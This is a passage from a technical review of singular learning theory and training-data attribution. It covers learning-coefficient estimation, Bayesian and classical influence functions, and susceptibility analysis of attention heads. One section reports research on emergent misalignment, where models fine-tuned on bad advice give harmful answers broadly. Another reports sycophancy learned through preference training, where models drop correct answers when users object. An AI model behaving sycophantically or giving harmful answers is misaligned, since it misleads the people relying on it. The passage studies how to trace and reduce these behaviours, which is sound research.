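The empirical loss on a finite dataset differs from the expected loss, which complicates the estimate. At β = 1, the average variance of the total loss approaches λ + ν′, where ν′ is the rate at which ν changes with β. In Watanabe's tanh network, λ is 5.6 and ν′ is 3.6, so the variance approaches 9.2. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proved that β²Var[nL] does approach λ at the higher temperature β = 1/log n. In a test on a mixture of two bell curves with an exact λ of 0.75, the average estimate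 was 0.835 for 50 examples and 0.764 for 1,000. Estimates from individual datasets of 1,000 examples still scattered by about 0.14. The error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so increasing n from 1,000 to a million removes less than a third of it.

The learning coefficient also affects which solutions have the most posterior probability. Lau and colleagues write the free energy of a region around a minimum as approximately nL + λ log n, where L is now the full loss at the minimum. If one region has a loss 0.05 higher than another but a λ lower by 10, then with 1,000 examples its higher loss adds 50 to its free energy and its lower λ subtracts 69, so it has more posterior probability. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 500 and the lower λ subtracts only 92, so the other region has more. A Bayesian model can therefore switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one as data accumulates,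 but this prediction does not cover taking more SGD steps.

### Cooling a model with redundant parts

In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) studied such changes in structure by varying β instead of the amount of data. For each model, Plummer chose an observable f that measures structure and computed its susceptibility, βVar[f]. This formula is the covariance identity with f as both the observable and the push.

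One experiment used reduced-rank regression, a form of linear regression that limits the rank of the coefficient matrix. The observable was the matrix's second singular value, which is zero if one direction is enough to describe the relation between inputs and outputs. As β increased, this value fell towards zero, and the susceptibility peaked near the temperature at which the rank collapsed.

In another experiment, a network with 10 hidden units learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Plummer measured the strength sⱼ of each unit by the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, and used

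(Σⱼ sⱼ)² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

as the effective number of units. This is 10 if all the units are equally strong and 1 if only one is active. The effective number fell as β increased, and its susceptibility peaked where the posterior contained networks with different numbers of active units. A mixture of bell curves showed a similar peak as the posterior settled on one of two symmetric solutions. In all three models, the WAIC correction declined as the posterior concentrated.

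Plummer compares these changes to phase transitions and calls the experiments illustrative. A peak on its own is weak evidence of a transition. For example, a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior and nL = w²/2 has posterior variance 1/(1 + β), so the susceptibility of w² is 2β/(1 + β)². This peaks at β = 1, even though the posterior only narrows smoothly around one minimum as β increases. A peak that became sharper as n increased would be better evidence.

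### Estimating λ around one trained network

Nobody knows how to compute λ exactly for most networks, and sampling the full posterior is impractical. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate a local learning coefficient around the trained weights w₀, using the localized posterior from the first section. Since the average of nL is λ/β, they define

λ̂ = nβ(⟨Lₙ⟩ − Lₙ(w₀)), with β = 1/log n.

The estimate comes from running SGLD from w₀, averaging the loss over the later steps and subtracting the starting loss. It is higher when moving the weights raises the loss in more directions.

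The pull towards w₀, of strength γ, affects the result. In a quadratic bowl with curvatures κⱼ, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σⱼ nβκⱼ/(nβκⱼ + γ).

A direction adds nearly one half to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if it is far below. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, this threshold is about 0.000014. With Baker and colleagues' settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, it is 10. Estimates made with different settings therefore reflect different sets of directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for nβ. A high value reduces bias but slows the sampler's movement, while a value that is too low may let it cross into another basin.

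The formula also assumes that w₀ is a minimum, which an intermediate checkpoint usually is not. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that on a constant slope with gradient g, λ̂ equals −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is negative even though a learning coefficient cannot be. Imai's variance formula does not subtract the starting loss, but on the same slope it gives the same number with a positive sign.

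Mini-batch noise is another problem for the variance formula, because the measured loss fluctuates even when the weights are fixed. Cai estimated this noise by evaluating the same weights on several mini-batches. In small networks trained on MNIST, it made up 77.5% of the measured variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs. After Cai subtracted the noise, the estimate reached a minimum in mid-training and then rose in all five.

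### How accurate is the sampling?

Deep linear networks provide a direct test because their exact learning coefficients are known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler took 50,000 steps on a dataset of a million examples.

Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but a substantial fraction of plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, worked over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, and the ranking often matters more than the exact value.

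Accuracy also depended on the kind of minimum. In a comparison on smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, where the most directions are free. The two adaptive samplers tended to overestimate λ at typical minima. These biases could distort a comparison between two trained networks if one is at a more degenerate minimum than the other.

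Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates become absurdly high or the run produces invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD can give plausible but wrong values. RMSProp-SGLD also gave more consistent estimates over training in a four-layer transformer whose true λ is unknown, but this does not show that the estimates were correct.

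No existing theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. The usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed that limit. These networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of dimensions in which the optimal weights are constrained, whereas the quartic loss has one constrained dimension and a λ of only 1/4. Accuracy on the benchmark may therefore not carry over to transformers.

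### What the estimate tracks in trained networks

Lau and colleagues estimated λ for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Raising the learning rate, reducing the batch size or increasing the momentum lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Most of the networks had nearly zero training loss, but their estimates still differed.

This agrees with the idea that a lower λ means better generalization, but longer weight vectors could also explain the result. ResNet-18 normally has normalization layers, so all three changes should lengthen most of its weight vectors, according to the balance that Kosson and colleagues derived. Doubling their length divides the curvature by four, so fewer directions exceed the threshold γ/(nβ). The estimate could therefore fall without the function becoming simpler. Rescaling the weights to a common length before sampling would test this.

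Most other results concern the timing of changes during training. In small transformers, changes in the estimate coincide with stages of learning, and versions of it restricted to single attention heads can distinguish heads with different roles. By 2026, researchers had applied the estimate and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. These results link λ̂ to stages of learning and components of the model, which is a weaker test of the theory than predicting the test loss from λ/n.

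Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked such estimates against a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B matches closing brackets to opening ones, at 154 checkpoints. They first altered the outputs of attention heads and other components to find which ones the model uses for this task. They then measured how tightly the task constrains the weights of each of the model's 144 components.

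The standard sampling method, SGLD, did not work at this scale. With the usual localization, it moved the weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. Localization strong enough to preserve the predictions almost entirely determined the samples. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same and calculated the contribution of ordinary curvature separately.

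Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints tracked changes in how much the task depended on it, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more informative about individual components. It tracked changes in their importance across the model, but not the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket-matching mechanism.

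## Influence functions: predicting the effect of a training example

WAIC depends on how an example's own loss responds when we remove that example. An influence function extends this to any observable φ by predicting how φ would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Researchers use influence functions to find which training data led to a model's behaviour, a task called training data attribution.

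### Two formulas for the same response

Let ℓᵢ(w) now be the loss on example i, and let bᵢ be a multiplier on it, so that training minimizes Σₖ bₖℓₖ(w). Every multiplier starts at 1, and removing example i lowers bᵢ to 0. At the minimum w*, the total gradient vanishes:

Σₖ bₖ∇ℓₖ(w*) = 0.

If bᵢ changes, w* has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to bᵢ gives ∇ℓᵢ + H dw*/dbᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian of the total loss, and therefore

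dφ/dbᵢ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

This is the classical influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017. The example's gradient acts as a force on the weights, and H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move in each direction.

The Bayesian version replaces φ(w*) with the posterior average of φ, using the same multipliers. Raising bᵢ is a push with F = −ℓᵢ, so the covariance identity gives

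d⟨φ⟩/dbᵢ = −Cov[φ, ℓᵢ].

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the localized posterior to apply this formula to trained networks. Their method needs no Hessian and does not require the trained weights to be at a minimum.

The two formulas agree when the posterior is a narrow Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. If φ and ℓᵢ are nearly linear across its width, their covariance is ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, as in the classical formula. The next term is ½Tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹), where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of φ and ℓᵢ. Since H grows in proportion to the number of examples n, this term is smaller than the first by a factor of about n.

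For example, suppose we estimate the mean of 10 measurements that average 1, and one of them is 5. Let ℓᵢ = (w − xᵢ)²/2 and φ = w. The Hessian is 10, and the outlying point has gradient −4 at w = 1, so its influence is 0.4 and the predicted shift on removal is −0.40. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is 0.1 and the covariance of w with the point's loss is −4 × 0.1, which gives the same prediction. The other nine measurements average 0.56, so the exact shift is −0.44. The predicted shift is a tenth smaller than the exact one because it keeps the curvature at 10, whereas removing the point lowers it to 9. With n measurements, it is smaller by a fraction 1/n.

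### A minimum without curvature

The formulas differ when the Hessian has no inverse. Suppose 100 examples have losses ℓᵢ = w⁴/4 + gᵢw, where the gᵢ sum to zero. The total loss is 25w⁴, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero. Raising bᵢ by a small amount ε moves the minimum to about −(εgᵢ/100)^(1/3). This cube root is infinitely steep at ε = 0, so the classical response doesn't exist.

The posterior still has a finite variance, about 0.068, so the Bayesian influence on w is −0.068gᵢ. For an example with gᵢ = 1, this predicts that removal raises the posterior mean by 0.068, and the exact rise is 0.067. Removal moves the minimum further, from 0 to 0.22. The covariance stays finite because it predicts the change in a posterior average, which here responds very differently from a single network at the minimum.

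Neural networks have many directions with little or no curvature, so H is usually damped by replacing it with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix. In the quartic example, the damped formula gives −gᵢ/γ, so the answer depends entirely on the choice of γ. The localized posterior has a similar problem. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their covariance is the damped classical formula, where γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. When this pull is much stronger than the curvature, the influence reduces to −∇φ·∇ℓᵢ/γ, which measures only how similar the two gradients are.

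### Retraining tests

We can test an attribution method by retraining a network on many random subsets of the data and comparing the results with predictions made by adding up the influences of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

Kreer and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, using 100 subsets of CIFAR-10. They mainly compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC, which approximates the classical formula by building each layer's Hessian from smaller matrices. Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, the two methods matched within the margin of error. The Bayesian method did slightly better when attributing to a small set of training examples and slightly worse with a large one. Both methods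 beat plain gradient similarity and TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients.

The scores varied substantially between repetitions, and the different methods' scores tended to rise and fall together. Part of the error may come from the experiment's design, because the network used to compute the influences had trained for eight epochs and the retrained networks for only one.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues finetuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on subsets of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the Bayesian method 0.110, even after a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the gap to poor sampling. This is plausible, since very strong localization alone would bring the score towards that of gradient similarity, not below it. They also sampled only the attention weights, which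 may have left out part of the response.

The Bayesian method's main advantage is its speed on large models when only a few influences are needed. EK-FAC first has to fit its matrices, which took up 41 GiB of storage for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster at computing the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 test completions. This advantage shrinks when there are many more influences to compute, because EK-FAC can reuse its matrices. On the small ResNet-9, EK-FAC was five times faster. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain the larger models to check whether the influences were accurate.

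The Bayesian method also gives the influence of every training token on every test token with little extra computation. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and the digit 3 to the word "three".

### The loss kernel

The same covariance can show which inputs a network handles in similar ways. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computed Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] for every pair of inputs, whether or not the network had trained on them. If the covariance is high, the same weight changes damage performance on both inputs, which suggests that the network relies on the same weights for both.

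Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97. If separate weights handle the two tasks, covariances between the tasks should be zero. Across 10,000 inputs, these covariances clustered tightly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map made from the kernel showed one cluster for each operation and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero. This was a favourable test because each operation had its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms. They had not traced the mechanisms independently.

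They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The kernel separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Among the animals, dogs, primates and birds formed their own groups. This structure matched WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels, although the network was trained only on the individual classes. The broad divisions appeared early in training and the finer ones later. Some of the strongest correlations followed texture instead of category, such as those between a fluffy coat and fluffy animals.

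### What the classical estimates measure

Doubts about influence functions in deep learning began with comparisons of their estimates against the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often erroneous in deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended strongly on weight decay and on the choice of test example.

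Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to differences in what the two measure. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum, while the classical formula describes a small move from the existing one. Damping also holds the weights close to their current values. And if the original network had not finished training, much of the change after further training comes from the extra steps rather than the missing example. The errors from treating the response as linear and inverting the Hessian approximately were much smaller.

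"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" proposed a quantity that the influence function formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, we start from the trained network and raise the loss on one example, while penalizing changes to the weights and to the network's predictions on the training data. The table gives the correlation between classical influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss for networks trained on MNIST.

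| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so most of the correlations with retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. The damped formula is the first-order approximation to the PBRF, so its high correlations with the PBRF are not very surprising. The correlations show that the effect of removing a single example is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The approximation's error rises sharply as more examples are removed together.

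Later work on language models adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to justify applying a damped formula to networks that have not converged. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF instead of retraining as the reference for measuring the influence of groups of examples. The PBRF is a sensible target for finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a developer who needs to know how retraining will turn out before deciding whether to remove data from the next training run.

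### Differentiating through a training run

Two training runs on the same data can also produce different networks if their initial weights or example order differ, and this noise can hide the effect of removing one example. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the initial weights and the order. The final weights are then a deterministic function of the multipliers bᵢ, and the chain rule gives its exact derivative.

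For SGD, let r_t be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to bᵢ. Each step changes it to

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)r_t − η∇ℓᵢ(w_t),

where H_t is the Hessian of the mini-batch loss and the last term appears only if example i is in the batch. For full-batch descent in a direction of constant curvature κ, with the example's gradient held fixed, T steps give

r_T = −∇ℓᵢ(1 − (1 − ηκ)^T)/κ.

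After long training, this approaches −∇ℓᵢ/κ, the classical formula. In a flat direction, it is −ηT∇ℓᵢ, which stays finite because training stops after T steps. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved under certain assumptions that classical influence is the long-training limit of this calculation even when the loss is not convex.

MAGIC computes the derivative backwards through the run, which gives the influence of every training example on one test loss at once. When a random 1% of the data was removed, its predictions for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model finetuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Kreer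 and colleagues, because Ilyas and Engstrom computed the correlation across subsets for each test example, while Kreer and colleagues define it across test examples within each subset.

This is strong evidence that linear response can predict the effect of removing small amounts of data from a network. The earlier failures came mainly from approximating the wrong derivative. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, which is expected outside the linear regime.

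MAGIC has two practical drawbacks. It needs a separate calculation for each test example, and each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training. It also requires the final network to depend smoothly on the training data, which standard training often doesn't guarantee. Training for a few hundred steps before the calculation begins usually fixes this, but the method then doesn't account for the effect of the data used in those steps.

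Long runs remain a problem because the derivative can grow exponentially where the curvature is negative, which makes the factor (1 − ηκ) exceed 1. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflowed for a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. Limiting the size of the gradients prevented the overflow, but the correlation between predictions and retraining results was only 0.17 to 0.22. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows in a 152-million-parameter model. Near-exact attribution works for finetuning and short stretches of training, but researchers have not yet shown that it works for a whole pretraining run.

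With a fixed random seed, an influence estimate describes the effect on one particular run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead predict how the distribution of outcomes over many runs changes. In a one-dimensional regression task, they found an example whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, an effect that an influence score based on averages would miss. They also found similar examples in MNIST and confirmed the effect by retraining.

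### Tracing emergent misalignment

Finetuning a language model on harmful data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have used attribution to find the training examples that contribute most to it.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) finetuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions. They used harmfulness ratings of sampled answers to define φ, computed each example's influence with EK-FAC, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of filtering the data.

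| Data removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |

The scores therefore rank the examples meaningfully, but removing the top fifth left most of the misalignment in place. Even examples with low influence were harmful. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, though the rate ranged from 20% to 60% across different samples. Some of the difference between high- and low-influence examples reflects how well the model learned the narrow task, because models trained on the least influential fifth were also worse at that task, which was to give bad career advice.

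Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC, so the inverse Hessian, which distinguishes linear response from gradient similarity, contributed little. Scores from two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, so a developer cannot rely on a small or unrelated model to identify the most harmful examples for a new one.

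Filtering worked better when the data contained a mixture of good and bad examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. Removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially lowered scores for the traits "evil" and "sycophancy". Their method outperformed standard influence functions by using the activity of an internal direction associated with the trait as φ, which made the results less sensitive to the wording of a single test answer. Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset.

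They also filtered OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations. Finetuning on all of it raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The best filter kept only 5% of the data and reduced the score to 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. This filter measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction instead of using an influence function, and ran about 20 times faster.

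### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Removing individual examples can completely fail to prevent a behaviour that comes from a weak pattern across the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses to each prompt, even though the data contained no explicit examples of this behaviour.

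They ranked the examples by comparing the change in the model's activations during DPO with the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. Removing the top 60,000 of about 260,000 examples did not reduce sycophancy. But the method had worked for Xiao and Aranguri, who filtered out 30,000 examples and reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

Linear response helps explain the failure. About 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so most of the dataset was redundant. At the full dataset size, the slope of sycophancy against the amount of data is close to zero, so each example has almost no influence even though the data as a whole cause the behaviour. A first-order prediction can therefore be correct for a small removal without predicting the effect of replacing the entire dataset.

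Changing a property shared by many examples did work. Much of the data paired preferred responses from a large, sycophantic model with rejected responses from a small, far less sycophantic model. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes how much preference training contributes to sycophancy in general. On three other sycophancy benchmarks, it finds that pretraining and supervised finetuning establish much of the behaviour and that preference training often adds little. The results are compatible because the tests and the sources of the preference data differ. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly during DPO in the original training of another model, Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a broad pool of models. Attribution that covers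 only the preference data would miss any sycophancy the model learned earlier.

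## Susceptibilities as a probe of structure in language models

An influence function can show which training examples affect a model's behaviour, but not which part of the model produces it. To study individual components, such as attention heads (units that let a language model draw on earlier text when it predicts the next word), Baker and colleagues use an observable that depends on only one of them. They estimate how this observable would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of material, such as code or legal text. Components that respond to the same data probably have related roles.

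### Mapping a magnet from its fluctuations

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the method with a second version of their simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins with three regions. Region A fills the left half. A horizontal wall splits the right half into region B above and region C below, so spins in B and C can affect each other only through A. Elliott and Murfet chose two probe spins in each region and drew 20,000 samples near the critical temperature, without applying a field. They then computed the covariance of each probe with the total magnetization of each region.

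| Probe spin | Covariance with A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | 25 to 41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower part of A | 25 to 41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11 to 16 | 25 to 41 | 0 to 1 |
| Both probes in C | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 25 to 41 |

By the covariance identity, multiplying these numbers by β = 0.44 gives the responses to a weak field. A field h on the upper probe in A would raise the magnetization of B by 6.6h and that of C by only 1.3h.

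This response matrix is enough to reconstruct the layout without the grid. Each probe covaries most strongly with its own region. The values near zero reveal the wall between B and C, and the two probes in A differ because one is closer to B and the other to C. However, Elliott and Murfet already knew the regions when they chose which spins to add together. In a language model, the architecture defines the components, but nobody knows in advance which patterns in the data are relevant to them.

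### An observable for one component

Let v be the weights of a component C and u all the other weights, with trained values v\* and u\*. Baker and colleagues use the excess loss from changing the component alone:

φ_C = L(u\*, v) − L(u\*, v\*).

Multiplying the average of φ_C by nβ gives the component's own local learning coefficient. The susceptibility therefore roughly measures how fast this coefficient changes as the data change.

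As before, the susceptibility to mixing in a small fraction of data from another distribution q′ is −Cov[φ_C, ΔL], where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on the training distribution. Since the loss on q′ is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words), the susceptibility is also an average. Each token y that follows a context x has its own score,

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L],

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Averaging the scores over q′ gives the susceptibility to q′, and averaging them over the training distribution gives zero.

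Baker and colleagues checked this decomposition by comparing average token scores with separately estimated susceptibilities. The correlation was 0.958 and the slope 9.8, close to the 10 expected for their mixing fraction of 0.1. Since the relation holds by construction, the comparison tests only how well the quantities were estimated.

The scores form a response matrix with one row per token and one column per component. A negative score means that changes to the component's weights that raise the overall loss also make the token less probable. Baker and colleagues interpret this as "expression", meaning that the component probably helps to predict the token. A positive score means that such changes make the token more probable, which they call "suppression".

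### Finding the induction circuit

The test model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Earlier studies had identified what many of the heads do. Two second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences: if "the cat" has appeared before, they help predict "cat" after the next "the". Three first-layer heads supply them with information about the current and previous tokens. The other six second-layer heads, called multigram heads, mainly help predict common short sequences of tokens.

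Baker and colleagues computed scores for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and emails, and applied principal component analysis to each layer.

| Principal component | Share of variance, layer 1 | Share of variance, layer 2 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.3% | 99.1% | All heads respond alike |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
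| Third | 0.7% | 0.1% | Partly closing brackets |

In the second component, all five heads of the induction circuit had positive weights and the other eleven heads had negative weights. This exact match with the known circuit is unlikely to be luck. The circuit also stood out in three more networks trained from different random seeds, in which different heads play these roles. The result held when the researchers drew new samples of tokens. The evidence for bracket matching was weaker. Five heads had positive weights in the third component, but ablation (removing a head's output) had linked only three of them to closing brackets.

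The analysis therefore recovers a real mechanism, but from less than 2% of the variation in the scores. Choosing the right component and interpreting it would have been harder without already knowing the circuit.

Individual scores depend on context as well as on the token. For one head, the scores of the token "to" clustered around a positive value in ordinary English and a negative one in mathematical typesetting commands. Token scores can help explain why a head responds unusually to a dataset. For example, one first-layer head had an especially negative susceptibility to code. Its average score on the space token was −1.89, compared with −1.49 for another head, and this difference accounted for more than a quarter of the gap between the two heads' total negative scores.

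Baker and colleagues also ran principal component analysis on whole-dataset susceptibilities measured throughout training. The analysis again separated the multigram heads from the induction heads, but it is only a partial check on the earlier result because it used the same kind of estimate.

In the examples Baker and colleagues plotted, token scores had almost no correlation with the change in loss after ablating the head. They also found no consistent relation between the scores and the direct effect of a head's output on a token's probability. They take the weak correlation with ablation as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. That may be true, but the terms "expression" and "suppression" still lack support from interventions on individual heads.

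### Why the heads respond alike

The dominance of the first principal component may come partly from the estimator. The observable φ_C requires samples in which only the component's weights move, but the formula also contains the average of ΔL over samples in which all weights move. Writing a subscript C for the restricted samples, we can split the estimate into two terms:

χ = −Cov_C[φ_C, ΔL] + ⟨φ_C⟩_C(⟨ΔL⟩ − ⟨ΔL⟩_C).

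Only the covariance term, not the product term, fits the interpretation of the sign as expression or suppression. The product term is positive when disturbing the whole network raises a token's loss by more than disturbing the head alone does, relative to the average token. The average ⟨ΔL⟩ is the same for every head. The multiplier ⟨φ_C⟩_C differs between heads, but standardizing the columns of the matrix removes it.

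A quadratic example shows how large the product term can be. Suppose every direction in weight space contributes equally to the excess loss, and one token's loss rises twice as fast as the overall loss in each direction. With 1,000 directions outside the head, the product term is 500 times as large as the covariance term and has the opposite sign. The token would get a positive score, a sign of suppression, even though damaging the head makes the token less probable.

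The measured scores fit this explanation. Disturbing the weights should raise the loss most on tokens the model predicts confidently. The scores were mostly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, which the context often determines, and negative for the starts of words, which are harder to predict. One could test the explanation by comparing the first principal component with the average rise in each token's loss when all the weights are disturbed. The smaller components describe differences between heads, so the shared term should affect them less.

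### Structure that appears during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked the scores of the same small transformer over training. They represented each token by its 16 scores, one per head, and plotted the tokens in two dimensions using UMAP, a method designed to keep nearby points together when reducing the number of dimensions.

The variance explained by the first principal component fell from 98.8% at step 900 to 95.2% at the end of training, so the heads' responses became somewhat more distinct. At step 900, different kinds of token were still mixed on the map. Between steps 900 and 9,000, the starts and ends of words moved towards opposite ends of the map. Repeated sequences separated from other tokens as the induction circuit formed. The circuit was complete by about step 17,500. The maps developed similarly in all four random seeds.

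Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens formed a separate group that the researchers named the "spacing fin". They had not known about this structure and concluded that the model has developed a way to count spacing tokens. The map is a good reason to look for such a mechanism, but it shows only that the heads respond distinctively to these tokens. Showing that the model counts them would require changing the proposed mechanism and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

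### Clustering tokens in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups automatically in Pythia-14M. They computed scores for 780,000 tokens in context. To focus on differences between components, they subtracted each token's average score across components, which removes most of the shared response. They then connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few connections to the rest.

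The analysis produced 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for formatting fell into different clusters, as did opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, the researchers judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens in most of them.

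Linearity could explain the clusters. We can break a change in the data into basic patterns, such as "a capitalized word follows a full stop", and the total response is the sum of the responses to those patterns. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should then have similar scores across components. Gordon and colleagues define the patterns using a singular value decomposition of the true next-token probabilities. Nobody knows these probabilities for natural text, so the explanation is difficult to test directly.

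They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at once. A feature counted as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the cluster's sampled contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

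This agreement is useful but easy to overstate. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, and each of the three layers examined had 32,768 candidate features. Many clusters consist mainly of one token, so any feature that detects that token could match. A comparison with groups of tokens chosen by spelling alone would show how much of the agreement depends on the tokens' function rather than their spelling.

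The method found fewer clusters in larger models.

| Model | Components | Sampling setting nβ | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 249 |

Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the decline probably reflects limits of the sampling or clustering. Gordon and colleagues suggest that noise in high-dimensional spaces and the greater number of overlapping patterns make the clusters less distinct. When the researchers recomputed the scores in each larger model, the groups found in Pythia-14M were still more connected internally than random groups.

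### Replacing the posterior with Gaussian noise

If the method measures the loss landscape, samples from the posterior should give better results than random changes to the weights. Gordon and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

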